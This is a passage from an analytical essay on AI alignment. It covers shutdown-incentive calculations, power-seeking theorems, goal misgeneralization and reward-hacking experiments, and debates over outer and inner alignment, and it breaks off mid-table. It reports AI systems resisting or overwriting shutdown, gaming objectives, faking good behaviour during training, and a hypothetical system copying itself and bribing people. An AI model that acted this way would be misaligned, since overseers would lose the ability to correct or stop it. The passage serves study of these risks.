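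Now suppose training has also given the agent a reason to allow shutdown, with a weight of 0.4 that the agent loses if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch then loses the agent 0.45 in total and gains it only 0.3, so it is better off leaving the switch alone. In general, let p be the probability that someone stops the agent, c the direct loss from disabling the switch, and w the weight on allowing shutdown. The agent is better off disabling the switch when the expected gain, pV, is greater than the total loss, c + w.

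| Situation | Gain from disabling (pV) | Cost of disabling (c + w) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.30 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Weight of 0.4 on allowing shutdown | 0.30 | 0.45 | No |
| No such weight, but only a 0.04 chance of being stopped | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| Weight of 0.4, and shutdown is certain | 1.00 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Weight of 0.4, and the task is worth 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |

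An agent that gives no weight to shutdown still leaves the switch alone when nobody is likely to press it, so a record of leaving it alone is poor evidence that an agent is corrigible. A weight of 0.4 does not make the agent safe in general, because the agent still interferes with the switch once the chance of being stopped rises above 0.45 or the task is worth more than 1.5. The weight would have to exceed 0.95, nearly the full value of the task, for the agent to leave the switch alone even when shutdown is certain.

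A backup also changes the calculation. If a second system would finish the job nine times out of ten, and the agent's goal is only that the job gets done, no matter which system does it, then the loss from being stopped is a tenth as large. The gain from disabling falls from 0.3 to 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 the agent loses by disabling. The imagined test of HAL with a second computer relies on this reasoning.

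The calculation is the same whatever V stands for. One agent might be developing a malaria vaccine as its operators intended, while another fills a warehouse with bottles nobody will buy, like the factory in Wiener's article. If their numbers are the same, both disable the switch. The people running the vaccine project may never notice, but the factory owner needs to stop an agent that is pursuing the wrong objective, and the switch no longer works.

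Instrumental convergence explains why an agent with some goal would resist being stopped, and misspecification explains why the resistance would be so harmful. A critic can reject either premise and keep the other. Russell uses both when he argues that machines pursuing objectives people gave them will take steps to avoid being switched off.

A supporter of the single-cause claim can fairly reply that an objective that puts no weight on shutdown is badly specified, since w is part of the objective too. But V and w are separate parts, like safety and control in the delivery example, and correcting one does not change the other. If the factory owner corrected the objective so that the agent made only bottles people would buy, and changed nothing else, the agent would still disable the switch.

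### What "most reward functions" means

The calculation starts from a known goal. The claim that *almost any* goal gives a reason to resist is much broader, and Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021). They used finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of reinforcement learning in which the world has a finite number of states and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and each state carries a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

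Shutdown is a terminal state in this model. An agent that enters it stays there forever and receives whatever reward that state has. Some reward functions therefore make shutdown the best choice, and the theorem is about how many do.

A small example shows how the counting works. An agent can go to the off state, room A or room B, and then stays there. One of the three places gives 5 points per step, another gives 2, and the remaining one gives 1.

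| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Room B |

Being off ranks first in two of the six orders, and the agent avoids it in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, the agent would avoid being off in nine out of ten orders.

Turner and colleagues say that avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most reward functions" if it passes a specific test. They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count the rearrangements for which avoiding shutdown is optimal and those for which accepting it is. Avoiding shutdown passes if its count is at least as high, whichever reward function they start from. "Most" can therefore mean as little as half. The test also counts every rearrangement equally, including those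 that designers are unlikely to write. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

The proof depends on a symmetry between the futures open to the agent after each of two actions. Swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. In the example, swapping the off state with room A does this. If a reward function makes off best, exchanging the rewards of off and room A makes room A best, so every reward function that favors shutdown has a matching one that favors staying on. Reward functions that make room B best also favor staying on, and they have no match among those that favor shutdown. The comparison also requires that the agent can't reach these futures by a third route.

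Turner and colleagues similarly define a state's power as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent starting there could do, not counting the reward for its current state. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The off state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Under this definition, an agent seeks power by keeping more options open.

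A stronger theorem, for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, needs less symmetry and so applies to more realistic environments, including the video game Pac-Man. If the player is about to run into a ghost, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

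The results hold for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent behave optimally. Their result depends instead on whether a decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that rearranging its parameters, such as the rewards it receives, can redirect its choices. Many procedures are retargetable, including some that are far from optimal and some that learn from experience. If there are more ways to redirect a procedure towards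 staying on than towards shutting down, most settings of its parameters lead it to stay on.

A remaining objection is that training shapes an AI system's goals, and nobody picks them by shuffling numbers. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. They call this the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did. When tested with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, a standard example of goal misgeneralization.

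Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent saw none of the states ahead of it during training, so its learned goal could rank them in any order. Rearranging the rewards of those states gives another goal that fits the training just as well. They assume that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but can return to certain other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If shutdown is still the best option, its reward must be higher than that of any such state, and swapping its reward with any one of theirs makes staying on best. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n out of every n + 1 of the rearranged goals, or at least 90 percent if n is nine.

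Even if the reward was correct throughout and the agent behaved perfectly in training, most of the goals that fit its training would still lead it to avoid shutdown, which counts against the idea that resistance needs a misspecified reward. The 90 percent figure depends on strong assumptions, so it is not a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, that the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The shutdown state must also be new to the agent, so the proof would not apply if developers regularly shut the agent down during training and rewarded it for allowing this.

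Training might also favour resistance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with broad goals of its own would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize misbehaviour. It would then earn high reward, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more openly. Bostrom had described a similar shift, in which an agent that calculates digits of pi cooperates with people only while cooperation yields the most digits. These are arguments about what could happen, and they don't establish how likely training is to produce such a model.

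### Useful is not the same as pursued

Critics have mostly questioned the inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. Thorstad separates three claims that people often merge when they state instrumental convergence: that power would help achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might help with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take.

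Both examples fit the shutdown calculation. The robbery has a large gain, but the weight against it is larger, and the fortune costs too much to pursue. Neither example is evidence that an AI system will have a weight like Thorstad's. They show only that anyone who predicts resistance has to address w and c as well as pV.

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. Their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds little to connect the two. This is a serious objection to forecasts of catastrophe, but it matters less for whether literal obedience and loss of control share a cause, since disabling a single off switch is already a small loss of control.

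### How far the counting can be trusted

Thorstad's more damaging objection to the theorem concerns what counts as a state. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In one such state, for example, the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland has four states and the same two rooms remain, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in four arrangements out of six. By the reasoning that predicted resistance, most reward functions now send the agent to Dreamland permanently.

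Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If real agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would instead treat Dreamland much like being switched off, which Thorstad thinks is more plausible, then the number of states on each side doesn't predict what they do. Either answer makes the theorem a weaker forecast, since a modeller can change the proportions by describing the same kind of inactivity in more detail. But the objection doesn't affect the calculation for a known goal, because a coffee robot in Dreamland delivers no coffee, however many states Dreamland contains.

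Thorstad also objects that rearranged goals are irrelevant to the agent at hand. An agent whose rewards are 5 for off, 2 for room A and 1 for room B will shut down, even though four other arrangements of those rewards would have kept it running. Those arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he isn't lucky to have turned out that way just because we can list other crimes he might have committed. He expects a capable learner with reasonably good training data to be similar.

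Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply. Training rules out many goals, but on their assumptions it leaves the ranking of unfamiliar situations completely open. Those assumptions are too strong, because learning systems apply much of what they learned in familiar cases to similar new ones. Thorstad is confident that they will carry over the right attitude to shutdown, but that is an assumption too. The disagreement is about how particular training methods generalize, so mathematics can't settle it.

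### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests the argument for resistance while granting much of what it needs. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. In any single choice between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either. That includes a choice between allowing and preventing shutdown, if nothing further depends on it.

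Biases appear when Sia has more than two options, or when one choice leads to others. Gallow finds that she leans towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that give her more choices later, and keeping her present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to argue against a bias towards survival. At each turn Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so random desires tend to favour it, even though it may kill her. The example separates having options from staying alive, but only because the safe option ends the game. With an ordinary off switch, being turned off ends the agent's choices, so the bias towards later choices that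 Gallow describes favours resistance, other things being equal.

The bias towards keeping desires bears even more directly on control. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. She can end up keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change what it wants, as developers do when they take a model offline to correct it.

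He still rejects the conclusion in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. A bias can make an action more likely than its alternatives without making it likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Tarsney replied to both critics in 2025 and accepted part of what they say. He drops the usual reinforcement-learning assumptions and lets an agent have any ranking of final outcomes, provided it maximizes expected utility. He concludes that power is still a convergent goal in this more general setting, but that knowing this often does little to help us predict what an agent will do. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. One option might bring more money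 and another more computing time, and which is worth more depends on those goals. Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and says it is unclear whether removing unwanted tendencies from AI systems will be difficult.

### Tests on language models

Gallow ends by calling for more careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Researchers have started to look for convergent goals in language models, but they don't always measure the same thing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical look at research on AI scheming, reports that experimenters often measure power-seeking as a tendency to evade human control or to win by illegitimate means. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a powerful program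 sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models that were asked to shut down while working through maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command.

Only the shutdown experiment tests the argument that began with Omohundro's chess robot. Nobody was trying to stop the agents that altered the board. They were gaming the objective of winning, as the simulated robots and coding agents gamed theirs.

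## Can control be lost even when the objective was specified correctly?

The single-cause claim, in its usual form, implies that a developer who gets both the instruction and the reward right should see neither literal obedience nor loss of control. The main reason to doubt this is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct reward learns a different goal and pursues it competently. Such a system can have the same reasons to resist correction as any other system with that goal.

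### How a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

The process begins when two or more goals would earn the same reward in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for red things earns as much as one that heads for doors, so something other than the reward determines which goal the agent learns, and no one can tell which it is from its behaviour in training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

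Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments designed to show this. In the best known, CoinRun, they trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

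When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. Randomizing its position in more levels reduced the misses further. The reward function was the same in every run.

A single training run produced different substitutes for the coin in two parts of the agent. The critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor, which chooses the moves, went straight through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So the agent had not quite learned to "reach the end of the level" either.

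An agent that gets stuck in a corner of an unfamiliar maze has also generalized badly, but it has lost a skill rather than pursued a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues think a wrong goal may be more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can reach much worse states. Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming in how the agent scores on its reward. The boat that circled in Coast Runners scored highly on the reward it was given, while the CoinRun agent scored poorly.

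*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any learning system and added new cases. In one, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step games, in which monsters are nearly always present and shields are worth collecting. They trained others on games of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all the agents on 200-step games.

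In the long games, the agents often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless. The agents trained on short games kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The short games contained the information needed to learn to prefer apples, since apples gave reward and shields never did. But an agent that always preferred shields could still do well for 25 steps.

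Shah and colleagues designed many of their cases to produce the failure, and they say the cases therefore reveal little about how often it occurs in practice.

### The same failure in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small open models on them by reinforcement learning. Some models saw the answers in shuffled order, while for others the correct answer was always option A. The reward never marked a wrong answer as right, but models in the second group could earn full reward by choosing A every time, without doing any maths.

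The researchers then tested every model on 135 new problems with shuffled answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scored about 67 percent after shuffled training. After always-A training, it chose A 99 percent of the time and scored 26 percent, roughly the score expected from guessing.

Many of these models could still do the maths. Mishra and colleagues used a second language model to count how often a model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong.

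| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with A always correct | Then retrained on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

The habit of choosing option A also spread to other subjects. On one prompt offering a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the always-A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act in 84 percent of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Retraining removed the habit unevenly. On 50 general-knowledge questions, two of the three retrained copies of that model still chose A about 84 percent of the time.

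In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters, about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appear under both labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model learned to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on label B.

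They also show mathematically why a tie between two goals tends not to last. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, in which policy *i* has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ in training, so the mixture earns R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Each weight depends on a number called its logit, which training changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

Suppose "go right" starts with a weight of 0.3, "get the coin" with 0.1, and clumsy play that earns nothing with the remaining 0.6. Both goals earn a reward of 1, so the average reward R̄ is 0.4, and their logits rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06. The logit for "go right" rises three times as fast only because it started with three times the weight, and the ratio between the two weights keeps growing.

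### From a wrong goal to a loss of control

None of these agents had an off switch to block, so the step from a wrong goal to lost control still rests on argument, mainly instrumental convergence. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, a company trains a system to write code, and programmers accurately judge each proposed change and merge the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and in training the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once it understands its own situation better, it copies itself onto other machines, steals money, and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the details quite implausible, but know of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe.

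Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that resists retraining, which is closer to loss of control. Each task has a year attached. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Developers who relied on recent data to correct such a model would always be too late. The researchers built in this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment shows that correct rewards can fail to remove a bad policy, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training creates one.

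### Outer and inner alignment

The standard terms for this come from Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment means that the reward matches the designers' intention, and inner alignment means that the learned goal matches the reward. The circling boat was an outer alignment failure, and the CoinRun agent was an inner alignment failure.

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment only for systems that search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Shah and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only whether the system competently behaves as if it had a given goal.

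The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the two failures as separate ways for a model to become misaligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) does the same, and adds that both can occur in one system when developers state a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly.

### Two readings of the paperclip maximizer

People usually cite the imaginary machine that turns the world into paper clips as an example of outer failure. In the common reading, a factory owner orders paper clips and the AI obeys without limit. Literal obedience then leads directly to loss of control, which makes the single-cause claim look obvious.

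The Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the paperclip example to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It reports that he meant a case in which people gave the AI a goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes settled on one that seems completely arbitrary to humans. The new name refers to tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for.

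The early texts don't settle this question. In what is probably the first mention of the paperclip example, on the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote of computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paper clips, and argued that this seems stupid to us only because of our own morality. He didn't explain how the machine got that goal. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) attributes the goal to well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. This still places the error in what people specified, although no factory owner gives a foolish order.

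Yudkowsky's account of the intended lesson may well be accurate, but Hubinger and colleagues only introduced the term "inner alignment" later, in 2019. The Alignment Forum entry also gives a different purpose for the example, which is to show that a highly intelligent system needn't share human values and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Neither point depends on where the goal came from.

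The single-cause claim depends on whether someone ordered the paper clips. If someone did, a better order would have prevented the disaster, but otherwise improving the order wouldn't help.

In "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the version in which nobody chose the goal. They rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sweetness enough to invent sweeteners without calories. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar comparison, using people who decide not to have children, but don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One important difference is that the CoinRun researchers could look at the result and change the training, which nobody could do for evolution, and moving a few coins helped a great deal.

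### Where the division blurs

Rohin Shah, who led the work on apples and shields, now advises against sorting failures into outer and inner. Shah's *Pop quiz* describes two scenarios put to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, programmers correctly judge every code change during training, and after deployment the AI builds farms where people must merge useless changes all day. Most called this an outer failure. The second adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to win people's trust. Almost all called this an inner failure. But the added detail is also consistent with the first scenario, so the first can't have been a clear case of outer failure.

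The failure is hard to classify partly because nobody knows what reward the programmers "would have" given for a change merged on a human farm, since no such case came up in training. The system misgeneralized if the objective was useful code, but the reward was wrong if the objective was a click on "merge". Shah suggests asking instead about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data.

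*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* makes a similar point about an AI that kidnaps people. How we divide the work between the reward and the training process determines whether the designer should have penalized kidnapping or the system should have learned to avoid it without being told.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo finds that the line between outer and inner misalignment blurs when a new situation differs greatly from training, and he proposes a causal test. A failure is outer if correcting a few rewards in training would have prevented it, and inner if the model was so inclined to misbehave that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. This is close to the test for a shared cause, since both depend on what would have happened if one factor had been different. It also makes the division a matter of degree. Shah objects that a failure often has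 no single root cause.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, may be a real example of misgeneralization. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected misgeneralization because a model trained mostly on innocent questions could have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues did not determine which explanation was correct.

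### Is an unsettled goal also a bad specification?

Supporters of a single cause can reasonably reply that CoinRun's reward function, though correct, was only part of what the researchers gave the agent. The researchers also chose the training levels, which didn't show whether the agent should seek the coin or the right-hand end. If developers specify a goal through rewards and training situations together, a training set that fits two goals equally well is an incomplete specification, much like an objective that leaves out safety.

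*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* defends a strong version of this view, in which any failure to generalize from training to deployment counts as an outer failure if training successfully optimizes its objective. Shah and colleagues also trace goal misgeneralization to underspecified feedback, but distinguish it from specification gaming, in which the feedback is wrong.

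This broader notion is useful because it covers paperclip disasters with or without an order and doesn't require an answer to Shah's quiz. It also suggests adding training situations in which the possible goals lead to different behavior, a remedy that often works. In their own version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

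Adding a few such situations to training isn't always enough. Suppose an agent always runs right and misses the coin on the one level in a thousand where it is somewhere else. Its average reward is only 0.1 percent below the maximum, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimize its largest shortfall in any situation instead of its average shortfall. The agent misses the whole reward on the unusual level, so training would focus on that level. Early results are promising, but current versions don't prevent misgeneralization in every case.

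The broader notion of underspecification is much weaker at predicting which systems fail. Failure requires it, but no training set covers every situation, so every learning system is underspecified, including the ones that behave well. The models in Mishra's table were trained on the same questions with the same reward, yet always-A training had a large effect on Qwen2.5-3B and a small one on Qwen2.5-14B. The data left the goal equally unsettled for both, so the difference must come from the models. Size alone doesn't explain it, because Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

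It also doesn't predict which goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In both studies, the training left open whether the agents should follow colour or shape.

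The order of training also affected the agents' goals. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another, and goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order could significantly change what the agent preferred at the end, even though the tasks and rewards were the same. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences, but only by modeling how learning proceeds from stage to stage, not just which goals the rewards allowed.

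### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, disputes how both sides of this argument tend to think about reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that trained agents won't value the reward signal mainly for its own sake, and that people shouldn't treat reward as a statement of how good outcomes are. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. In Turner's words, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner therefore sees no need to state everything we want in a reward and then make a system care only about that. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a summary from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reports Turner's view that each step of that plan contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

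An experiment that Turner suggested supports the idea that reward also strengthens the reasons behind an answer. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) used coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by cheating. With a prompt that encouraged cheating, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on only its honest solutions, but replaced the prompt with a more neutral one. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than before, and nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on only cheats. A comparison model, trained on its own honest solutions without the switch of prompts, cheated less.

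The written reasoning that came with the honest solutions probably explains this result. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages and said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, so training strengthened that way of thinking along with the honest code. A commenter suggested that filtering had mostly left problems where cheating was awkward, though the researchers had drawn ten attempts at each problem to limit this. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice variant, and say it is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

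Turner's claim that agents won't come to value reward itself is less secure, given o3's growing preference for whatever its grader would reward. o3 might have learned a habit of satisfying graders rather than a desire for reward, and its choices alone are not enough to tell which.

Supporters of a single cause could widen the meaning of "specification" again to include the reasoning that training strengthens, the order of the tasks and the model's starting tendencies. Their claim would then be a version of answer (c), that both failures come from competent pursuit of an unintended goal, wherever the mismatch arose. It would no longer support correcting the reward, the advice that made answer (b) attractive. Shah points out that if feedback is wrong only about situations that never occur in training, fixing it does not change the trained system. In CoinRun, every training coin was at the right-hand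 end of the level, so doubling the reward for coins in the middle would not have changed what the agent learned.

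## Does understanding what people mean prevent literal behaviour?

The AI that steered a boat in circles in Coast Runners had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have understood that its designers wanted it to finish one. A far more capable system would understand this. Some critics conclude that any machine clever enough to escape human control would also see what its instructions were meant to achieve, so a literal-minded superintelligence is a contradiction in terms. If they are right, literal obedience is a failure of weak systems and should fade as AI improves.

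### Too clever to be literal

The psychologist Steven Pinker popularized this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that the disaster scenario requires two unlikely premises, that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge without testing it, and that a machine intelligent enough to rewire brains would misread a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to include that ability.

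Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned the objection into a full argument. The nanny of the title is a machine whose goal is to maximize human happiness, and which therefore puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine able to overpower everyone would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Words like "happiness" have blurred edges, calculations have to stop somewhere, and designers make mistakes.
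2. If the people who wrote the goal protest against the drip, their protest is strong evidence of such a mistake.
3. A machine that ignores this evidence is treating its conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. No system with such a contradiction at its core could be an unstoppable superintelligence.

Loosemore calls the assumption in the third step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks Omohundro's argument about resistance to shutdown also depends on it, since only a rigid reasoner would pursue one goal so fanatically. Like proponents of the single-cause claim, Loosemore traces both failures to one flaw, but he denies that any clever system would keep it. He argues that a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself to take more context into account.

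The argument's weak point is the word "mistake", which can mean a false belief or a goal that the designers regret. The nanny can agree that nobody intended the drip. This contradicts its plan only if its goal is to do what the designers intended. If its goal is a high reading on some measure of happiness, the drip still gives the highest reading. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers the protest with "I don't care", but that answer, though terrible, wouldn't be illogical.

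Loosemore makes a stronger argument in proposing "checking code", a part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to check with them first would do that without checking. This is a fair question, because a rule about what to do before acting differs from a target to maximize. But then the rule makes the machine safe, and engineers have to install it because the machine's intelligence doesn't provide it.

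A reader who replied to Loosemore on the forum LessWrong objected instead that the drip is only an illustration. Designers can probably guard against any particular disaster, but they can't expect to think of them all in advance.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a related fault in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. They reduce the argument to two premises. The "singularity claim" is that AI may become superintelligent, and that people would then lose control of it. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

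Müller and Cannon argue that each premise relies on a different sense of "intelligence". To take control from people, a machine would need general intelligence, including the ability to look beyond the task it was set. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use different senses, and they argue that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense.

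The argument shows that defenders of the catastrophe case need to say which sense they mean, but they can reply that a machine able to question its goal may still keep it. The machine has to judge the goal by some standard, and if its only standard is the goal itself, it will usually decide to keep it. This is why Bostrom expects many agents to protect their present goals.

The dilemma also has little bearing on smaller losses of control. An agent needs only instrumental skill to find and disable its off switch. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

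### The outcome pump

The usual reply to all these critics is that knowing what someone wants is different from being motivated by it. Its best-known source is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, containing a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The pump can also make some outcomes more likely than others. If it resets 99 percent of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1 percent of those in which it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

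In the story, the owner of a pump uses a wheelchair and can't rescue their mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump almost always resets futures in which someone presses its Regret Button, but a burning beam falls and kills the owner as they reach for it.

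A calculation shows why the button fails. The final chance of each future is proportional to its natural chance multiplied by the chance that the pump keeps it. Suppose the pump keeps one in a million futures where the mother stays inside, one in a thousand where a firefighter carries her out, and nine in ten where an explosion throws her much farther.

| Future | Natural chance | Final chance without the button | Final chance with the button |
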